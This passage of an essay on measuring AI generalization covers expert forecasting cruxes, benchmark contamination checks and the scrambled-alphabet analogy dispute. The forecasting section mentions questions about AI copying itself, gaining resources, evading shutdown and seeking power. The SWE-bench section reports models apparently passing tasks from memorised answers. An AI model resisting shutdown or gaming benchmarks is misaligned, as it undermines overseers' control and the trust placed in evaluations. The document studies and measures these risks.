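H is the entropy of the person's estimate. FRI's example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, which leaves her with 0.722 bits of uncertainty. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28% (0.855 bits), and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7% (0.627 bits). Her average uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627 = 0.707 bits. The answer would reduce her uncertainty by an average of 0.015 bits, about 2% of the reduction from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

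A score of 2% was high for the concerned group. FRI also took each person's single best question, and the median score across people was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

Value of discrimination is about two people, and measures how much less they should disagree, on average, once they know the answer. The best near-term question on this score was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI illustrated it with a sceptic, "Blake", and a concerned participant, "Yael":

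| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the two probabilities in the top row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1.0 less than before. FRI's actual score uses a logarithmic scale, on which the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. Its published figure of 1.2 points out of 22.7 seems to come from that percentage.

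The gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates will narrow only if the testers find nothing, because Yael's estimate will then fall a little. If the testers find dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate will rise much more than Blake's and the gap will grow.

The result also depends on whose probability we use. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7, because people can't coherently expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. If both had given the event the same probability, the expected gap could not have shrunk. A question should bring two people closer together only if they disagree about its answer as well as about the larger dispute, which is also what a discriminating experiment requires.

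### Which questions mattered

Each camp's most informative near-term question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics' was about superforecasters. Neither question tests anything about AI directly, but when a respected colleague changes their mind, it is a sign that persuasive new evidence has turned up.

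Six questions had no value for the median member of either camp, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps. Poor wording may have been the problem with others. Both camps cared whether AI systems tend to seek power and self-preservation, but a question about published demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who judged the demonstrations.

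There was also a mathematical limit on how much the experts could expect to change their minds, since someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Much of the disagreement was about a period that no test before 2030 could cover. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

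FRI also tried a different way of finding questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their estimate of the risk of AI-related extinction by 2100, and what would matter next if those events happened. The answers form a branching tree, and the team turned them into 75 forecasting questions.

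Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

That is a large difference, but the comparison was with a weak alternative. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, whether or not the answers bear on extinction. The eight raters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they made quick judgements about very unlikely events. They rated how far they expect to update, and FRI can't check whether they will until the questions resolve. Still, asking experts what would change their minds seems to produce better questions than relying on popularity, although it took more than 20 interviews.

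### From AI risk to generalization

Tests of generalization may be more informative than FRI's low-scoring questions, which had to bear on an event as late as 2100, with many uncertain steps in between. Suppose someone undecided about whether a model has learned a general method runs the 80/20 test from the previous section, which is worth 0.28 bits on that question. Suppose they also put the chance of AI automating most office work by 2035 at 60% if the model has a general method and 40% if it doesn't. A pass then moves their office-work forecast from 50% to 56%, and a fail moves it to 44%, so the test is worth only about 0.01 bits on that forecast. Experts trying to settle a dispute about generalization should therefore score their tests against the claim about generalization and treat the long-range forecast separately.

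One of FRI's questions shows how much a crux depends on what is being forecast. The question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the median concerned participant thought 10% likely and the median sceptic 20%. It scored near zero for both camps. The proofs of 2026 appear to have settled it with a yes, and similar results moved Patel's forecast for superintelligence forward by years. Patel was forecasting when AI would arrive, but FRI's participants were concerned with whether it would destroy us. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was slightly lower if AI solved such problems than if it didn't.

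The FRI project is probably most useful for showing what kind of evidence each side would accept. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group said that years without a demonstration would reassure them. Sceptics and optimists about generalization could likewise commit to revising their views depending on whether demonstrations appear, provided they first agree on what counts as one.

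### Exchanges that named a test of generalization

In late 2023 Habryka hosted a three-hour written dialogue between Ajeya Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy), Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at the research group Epoch). Their median estimates of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 13 years away for Cotra, 4 for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil. They discussed a demanding kind of generalization they called savannah-to-boardroom transfer, because humans evolved as hunter-gatherers but can run companies. In a modest version, an AI trained on one genre of video game would quickly learn another.

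Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected a large improvement in transfer within a few years. Erdil said that seeing one would bring his dates close to Cotra's, and Cotra said that extreme transfer would bring hers close to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider this a crux, because he thought AI could speed up its own development without such an improvement. Cotra leaned the same way and compared such systems to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. In her analogy, training would give an AI engineer instincts for coding that would not make it quick to learn unrelated skills.

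Kokotajlo then described a scenario in stages, and each of them estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 as it unfolded:

| Latest event in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| It becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
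| Millions of people treat a newer model as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

We can calculate likelihood ratios from these numbers, and both of Erdil's ratios below depended on details that the scenario left out. The video game stage multiplies Cotra's odds by 1.7 but Erdil's by only 1.3, even though he cared more about transfer. He had assumed that the games would resemble ones the model had already seen, and Cotra pointed out that someone with his views should want to know how the model was trained. The last stage multiplies Erdil's odds by about 44. He had taken it to mean that AI was running the whole laboratory, and said that he would be far below 95% if it was only doing the research.

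In early 2025 Cotra commented on how the forecasts had held up. She had moved her own dates earlier, mainly because AI agents were improving at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had also expected a product that could book flights and reserve restaurants to arrive before agents mastered hour-long coding tasks, but the coding came first. That fits the grizzly-bear picture fairly well. Another commenter judged that progress had been much faster than in Erdil's median scenario. Erdil's current median for full automation is 2040, more than 20 years earlier than his 2023 figure for remote jobs. The two questions aren't identical, but he seems to have changed his forecast a lot even though nobody ran the transfer test.

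Cotra had a more practical discussion with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in April 2025. Narayanan argues that AI has to learn many skills inside real organizations, where data arrive slowly and mistakes are expensive, and that this puts a speed limit on progress. Cotra suspects that companies could get most of the way with games, simulations and internal use. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discussed several results that would count against the speed limit:

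- **A skill built in the lab.** Narayanan said that the most convincing experiments would develop a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were self-driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- **A reliable but slow agent.** If a small team could make an agent reliable enough for shopping, even at an impractical cost, he would find that "super convincing".
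- **A general assistant.** A personal assistant that could send emails and book flights without special setup by 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift" for him.
- **Fluency from a phrasebook.** A model would learn a language absent from its training data from a phrasebook alone. Researchers had already tried something similar, but Cotra was dissatisfied because the model did not have to become fluent. Narayanan agreed that the standard should be human-level fluency.

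These are much closer to tests of generalization than anything on FRI's list. But the exchange was lopsided, since Cotra mostly proposed results and Narayanan said how he would react. Neither gave probabilities or said what failure would show. Narayanan distrusts narrow yes-or-no questions and would prefer to compare whole worldviews using a collection of indicators. That makes it harder to pick a convenient question, but leaves more room to argue afterwards about which view the indicators favour.

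In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argued in *AI 2027* that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve very quickly. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project also argues against strict speed limits. The two camps have debated at least three times, according to the AI Futures Project. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

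They explained why in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps thought that AI could match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores would therefore fit both views, whether or not agents were reliable. Both camps also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the results of 2026 surprised both camps, so they don't favour either view.

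They do disagree about whether developers in a laboratory can build "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn and adapt at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will need a feedback loop with the real world. This is the speed-limit dispute again, and Narayanan's lab-built skill would test it directly. The joint essay promised metrics for telling the two futures apart but gave none.

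### What has become of the proposed tests

Some of the tests have had informal trials. Narayanan regularly asks new models to play rock-paper-scissors and go first, then asks them why he always wins. He used this to illustrate a lack of context that he doubts better reasoning can fix. GPT-4o did not understand the situation. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, noticed that he was choosing moves to beat it but was still confused about taking turns. The general assistant had not arrived when Cotra reviewed her forecasts in early 2025. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't edit his videos suggests that assistants still have large gaps, although booking flights and sending emails is easier than editing videos.

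The more important tests are still too vague for anyone to pass or fail. Nobody in the 2023 dialogue specified which two genres of video game to use, how much practice to allow or what score to require. Nobody has said how much real-world data a lab-built skill may use before it stops counting. Cotra also pointed out that outsiders don't know what a model trained on. If a model planned a wedding well, they could not tell whether it had already practised on thousands of them.

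## Fresh test sets and checks for contamination

The simplest way to find out whether a model has trained on a test's questions is to write a new test. Researchers create new questions using the same procedure as for the old ones, give both sets to the same models and compare the scores. A model that has the skill should score about the same on both sets, so a lower score on the new one suggests that the model memorized the old questions. This assumes that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure.

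### ImageNet rebuilt

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For almost a decade, researchers tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs, adjusted their models and kept the versions that scored best. Many people suspected that the models had become fitted to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took photographs from the same website as the original team, uploaded at about the same time, and paid online workers to check the labels in nearly the same way.

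Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 pictures, chance moves a score by only about one point either way, so it couldn't explain the drop. Either the models had overfitted to the old pictures or the new pictures were harder, and any single model's drop fits both explanations equally well.

Recht and colleagues separated the explanations by testing dozens of models from a decade of research. Overfitting should be worst in the newest models, which came after the most rounds of adjustment, so much of their lead should have disappeared on the new test. But the ranking hardly changed, and the newer models' lead grew slightly. A straight line fits the results well:

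new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. The feared kind of overfitting would have produced a slope below 1. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the slope was 1.69.

That left difficulty as the likely cause, and the team found a way to vary it. Workers had looked at grids of pictures and selected the ones that matched a label. The team built three test sets using different rules about how many workers had to select a picture:

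| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers selecting each picture | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, but a detail of data cleaning made average accuracy vary by 14 points between them. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet (2012).

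Years of tuning could still have inflated every model's score on the old test by the same few points, since that would have left the ranking and the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably require pictures drawn from exactly the same pool as the original test, such as a random portion that the original team had kept hidden, and they knew of no such set.

### School arithmetic rewritten

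A more direct worry with language models is that the test questions themselves may be in the training data. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a private counterpart, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Finally, the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The whole process left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

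The team then checked whether the new problems were harder than the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, before GSM8k existed, also scored about the same on both sets. This is good evidence that the new test was no harder.

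The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old set, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. For a single model that gets about 70% right, a gap of up to 4 points could easily be chance, so a pattern across a family is more convincing than any one small drop.

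Even the overfitted models could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, while a model that had only memorized answers would have solved almost none. The best models may have held up because their developers cleaned the data better, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic for leaks not to matter. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that the company cleaned the data for just that one.

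A fresh test can show that a score is inflated without showing why. Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned the old questions higher probability, a sign of having trained on them, tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest (0.36). Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned them a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it using a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed the correct steps on to it. Other developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8k. The Llemma models had trained on a few of the actual questions but showed hardly any drop.

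### Looking for leaked questions

Writing a second benchmark takes a lot of work, so researchers have developed easier ways to check for contamination. All of them can miss leaks, and paraphrased copies of test questions are the hardest to catch.

The most direct check for contamination is to search for the text of the test questions. Developers can split each question into short runs of words and remove training documents that share too many of them. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met that standard. Some of these may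 be false alarms, since a web page isn't necessarily in a model's training data. The search can also miss contamination, because a reworded question may share no eight-word run with the original, and a translated one won't share any.

Benchmark creators can make leaks easier to spot by putting a canary, a long random string, in every file. Developers can then filter out documents that contain it, and a model that can recite the string has almost certainly trained on one of them. This fails when someone copies a question without the canary, and a paraphrase is unlikely to include it. Few benchmarks have a canary. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, does, but *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four other popular benchmarks, including MMLU, that don't.

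Another approach is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong answer option, told six models which option was correct and asked for the missing text, reasoning that nobody could work out the exact wording of a wrong answer. In a second version, they hid one word of the question. Counting both versions, they flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorized.

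That figure is probably much too high. It counts every option for which a model produced at least half the words, and every hidden word a model filled in correctly, though people can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never read. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14.2% of the time, and some of those options may have been guessable, such as a missing number in a series. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of ordinary questions right, which is close to random guessing and looks like a scoring fault. The method can also miss real leaks, because a model that learned from a paraphrase may answer correctly without being able to reproduce the original wording.

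The study needed a comparison with questions that the models could not have seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) makes that comparison for a similar test, in which a model reads the start of a problem and must continue it word for word. Wu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark after reading the first 60% of each, but almost none of the problems published after its training. This finding has cast doubt on some reported gains from reinforcement learning. Models that read 80% of a problem sometimes complete even new ones, because only a few predictable words remain. *How Much Is Left Matters* found no such false alarms when models read 40% to 60%, so the Qwen result holds up.

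Order-based tests check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order. That order is often arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should be no more likely to favor it than any other. A tester measures the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 random shuffles. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. This false-alarm rate is reliable as long as the order is arbitrary and doesn't run, say, from easy to hard. But the test misses questions that entered the training data one at a time, in another order or in paraphrase. It also requires the model's output probabilities. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that fully closed models provide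 only text, so outsiders can't run the test on them.

Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text do badly when the text appeared only once or twice in the training data. *Excess Separability* cites a probe of models' internal activity that scored 54 for texts that appeared once and 52 for texts that appeared twice, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Finally, testers can check a model's claimed cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data, by asking about later events. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more or less than 2% in that quarter. They included models trained only on text from before the quarters in question, which should have been guessing. One of these scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, apparently because its default answers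 for different periods happened to match the economy's good and bad years. Testers therefore need to compare a suspect model's score with the scores of models that can't know the answers. Six of the seven modern models scored higher than those models.

Arunkumar and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents from the US central bank. The latest were from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff, so a stated date can be wrong for a given kind of text. They asked too few questions to show whether models remembered individual quarters, and this kind of test can easily miss a small leak. Using only questions published after the cutoff doesn't rule out contamination either, because a new question may paraphrase an old one.

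These methods perform poorly in practice. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 checks (60%) gave the right answer. If a check is right 60% of the time whether or not there was a leak, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Some checks fail because the "clean" texts used for comparison differ in subject or date from the suspect ones, and others because the sample is too small. One method in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports a leak whenever p is below 0.1, so it should wrongly flag about one clean model in ten even when all its assumptions hold. A negative result is even weaker evidence. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

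Rewording the questions doesn't reliably get around the paraphrase problem. When Reddy and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the new version also referred to key people and things indirectly. Two models lost about 15 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 9 points on the plain paraphrases, which it had written itself. Rewording can make a question harder, so a lower score doesn't prove a leak. A steady score doesn't rule one out either, because a model that trained on several paraphrases of a question would probably cope well with one more.

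### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets a real bug report from a public software project and tries to write a fix, which hidden tests check. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping it.

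One was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, using up to 15 rounds of varied prompts. All three had memorized some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment from the original code word for word and named the file it came from. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the official fixes while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed the answers.

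The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many hidden tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The audit covered only hard tasks, and the 82 faulty ones make up about 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, barely above the record at the time.

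The two faults make each other worse, because a model can pass an unfair test by memorizing what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had added it. A programmer who knew that software well might have remembered this too, so not every case is clearly cheating. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Its evidence shows that models had memorized some tasks, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

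OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one example from The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must have passed some broken tasks, through luck, memory or lenient tests. The hidden tests still needed checking even though the newer tasks had reduced contamination.

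### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaks are the main reason scores rise, benchmarks whose questions stay private should hold out longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked into this as part of a study of 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart, and they measure saturation from the scores of the top five:

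saturation index = exp(−(gap between first and fifth ÷ uncertainty of that gap)²)

On MATH-500, the first- and fifth-ranked models scored 99.2% and 98.2%. That 1-point gap is smaller than the study's estimated uncertainty of 3.4 points, and the index is 0.92. Values of 0.7 or more count as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The exact number depends on how one estimates the uncertainty, but the ordering of the benchmarks is fairly stable.

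Private and public benchmarks were about equally saturated. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark, and they suspect that developers gradually optimize for any fixed style of test, even without seeing the questions. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Finding two of those four saturated, for example, would be only 1.8 times as likely if privacy made no difference as if it halved the chance of saturation. The study also didn't compare how quickly the benchmarks became saturated. And a benchmark can have a high saturation index without high scores: LiveBench, whose questions are regularly replaced, had an index of 0.99 with the top models at around 79%.

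The study is therefore mild evidence against the idea that leaks explain most of AI's progress. Simple arithmetic is stronger evidence. Suppose a model would get 75% on a test without leaks, and 14% of the questions leak, close to the share that Reddy and Karmakar found online. If the model then gets every leaked question right, its score rises by only 3.5 points. A larger leak would also have a limited effect. The best model in the original MATH paper scored 6.9%. If a model like that had memorized the answers to 54.6% of MATH-500, the share that Qwen could recite, it would score about 58%, far below today's 99%. Paraphrased copies of the remaining problems could raise the score further, but the small drops of the best models on GSM1k suggest that leaks are not the main cause of progress. Leaked answers also could not explain the open mathematical problems that AI has solved in 2026.

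### What a fresh test can decide

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he describes them as fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they drove progress anyway, and some of his earlier work suggests an answer. He and Avrim Blum designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which limits what competitors can learn from the test set and so keeps them from overfitting to it, even over many attempts. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been following something similar without meaning to. Their results imply that a benchmark's ranking of models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, at least until the top models' scores bunch together, as they have on MATH-500.

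Experts who want to know whether a score depends on leaked questions could improve on both ImageNet and GSM1k by setting aside a random portion of a benchmark's questions before publishing the rest, as *Excess Separability* recommends. The two portions then differ in difficulty only by chance, which solves the problem Recht and colleagues ran into. Suppose the benchmark's developers write 2,000 questions, publish half and wait for the next generation of models. If a model gets about 80% right, a gap of more than 3.5 points between the halves is unlikely to be luck, and exposure to the published half is the obvious explanation. Testers should run both halves on the same version of the model. Michaelov and colleagues cite a case in which accuracy at recognizing prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart.

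This would settle whether the model needs to have seen the questions, but not whether it is blending similar examples, as sceptics suspect, because GSM1k's problems were designed to resemble the old ones. If the sceptics give a model a 90% chance of doing equally well on such a test and their opponents give it 95%, success favours the opponents by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The more closely a fresh test matches the old one, the better it detects leaks, but the less it shows about whether the skill extends to a new kind of task.

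## Familiar problems with one thing changed

A counterfactual variant is a familiar problem with one rule changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. It is more likely than a fresh test to distinguish a general method from a skilful blend of similar examples. A model with a general method can still apply it under the new rule, so its score should drop only a little, while the score of a model that relies on remembered answers, or on habits that fit only the usual rule, should drop a lot.

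*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) named these tests and set out both predictions. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on usual and altered versions of tasks such as logic, programming and drawing. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but worse than on the usual ones. This suggests that they have some general ability and also depend to some extent on familiar conditions. Both camps could still argue about whether the altered tasks were fair.

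*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a milder change by turning GSM8k's school arithmetic problems into templates and swapping in new names and numbers. Accuracy tended to fall when only the numbers changed, and it fell much further when a problem included an extra sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The models tested are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

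### A letter puzzle in a scrambled alphabet

The longest argument over a counterfactual variant concerns letter-string analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moved forward one place in the alphabet. The counterfactual variant uses a scrambled alphabet, in which one stretch runs b f z t n j and the last six letters are p d i c s e.

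In a reordered alphabet, n comes right after t, and s comes right after c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s, because the rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would put d after c and answer p d i d.

### The analogy dispute

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 university students letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. The problems used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or removing a repeated letter, and some added a complication, such as reversing the second string. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. Webb and colleagues also devised "digit matrices", three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing, modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Nobody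 had published such grids before, and GPT-3 did better on them than a group of 40 students. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without specific training.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss letter-string problems, so GPT-3 could have learned from similar ones. They scrambled the alphabet and made the letters move by two places instead of one. GPT-3 then got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did well only at sorting and at removing a repeated letter, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

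Before testing people, Hodel and West showed the new problems to Webb, who expected people to find them much harder too. But 121 students did about as well on them as on the originals. This was fair evidence against the prediction, though the result may have depended on who took the test. When Webb and colleagues later gave scrambled-alphabet problems to people recruited online, the two-place problems were clearly harder than the one-place ones, and people solved only about half of them.

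Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more careful version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and made seven alphabets of each kind, so that the result would not depend on one odd ordering. They also made alphabets out of symbols. Across all the alphabets, 263 people got 75% of the simplest problems right, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, because everyone did badly. On problems with one added complication, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%.

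They also altered the digit matrices, and those results are harder to explain away. When the missing cell could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine trials that tested this, so it hadn't misread the format. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's. GPT-4 had evidently learned something more abstract than number sequences, but could apply it reliably only when the answer came last, where a text predictor would normally supply it.

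### Was it the analogy or the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogical reasoning. To see how far a letter has moved, a solver must work out its position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. This is an example of Duhem's objection, where the auxiliary assumption is that the model can count well enough to do the task.

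They tested the idea by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote short programs that looked up each letter's position. It solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems, roughly as well as people. On two-place problems that asked it to extend a sequence, it got nine out of ten wrong, and it used code to measure the step only in the one it got right.

The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), added controls. GPT-4 without code got 21.7%. The version with code got 22.5% when told not to run any, so its higher score with code came from running it. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped, but not enough to match people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

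Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They pointed out that solving the puzzle above only requires understanding "next" and applying it to a new list, not knowing that c is the 24th letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the letter after a given one, it was right every time, even in the scrambled alphabets.

Both measurements can be correct. A model may be able to name the letter after t when asked, and still fail to notice, unprompted, that n is that letter. Lewis and Mitchell count noticing this as part of the analogy the test is meant to measure, while Webb and colleagues treat it as only preparation. No score on this task can settle that disagreement, but the two sides could have discovered it in 2023 by writing down which skills they considered auxiliary.

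Each side did give some ground:

- **Webb and colleagues** accepted that writing code is not how people solve these problems, and that the code arguably turned an unfamiliar letter problem into a familiar number problem. They replied that people also solve new problems by recasting them as old ones. They also allowed that models may depend on something like retrieval in other areas, such as logic.
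- **Lewis and Mitchell** accepted that models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, and that GPT-4 with code matched or beat people on several kinds of problem. They had used only simple prompts, and left step-by-step reasoning for later work.
- **Hodel and West** held that a comparison with people can neither establish nor refute the ability. Adults outscore children, they noted, but children can still reason. They used people only to check that the problems were sound.

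### The same puzzle in 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on the scrambled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems at each step size.

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
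| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

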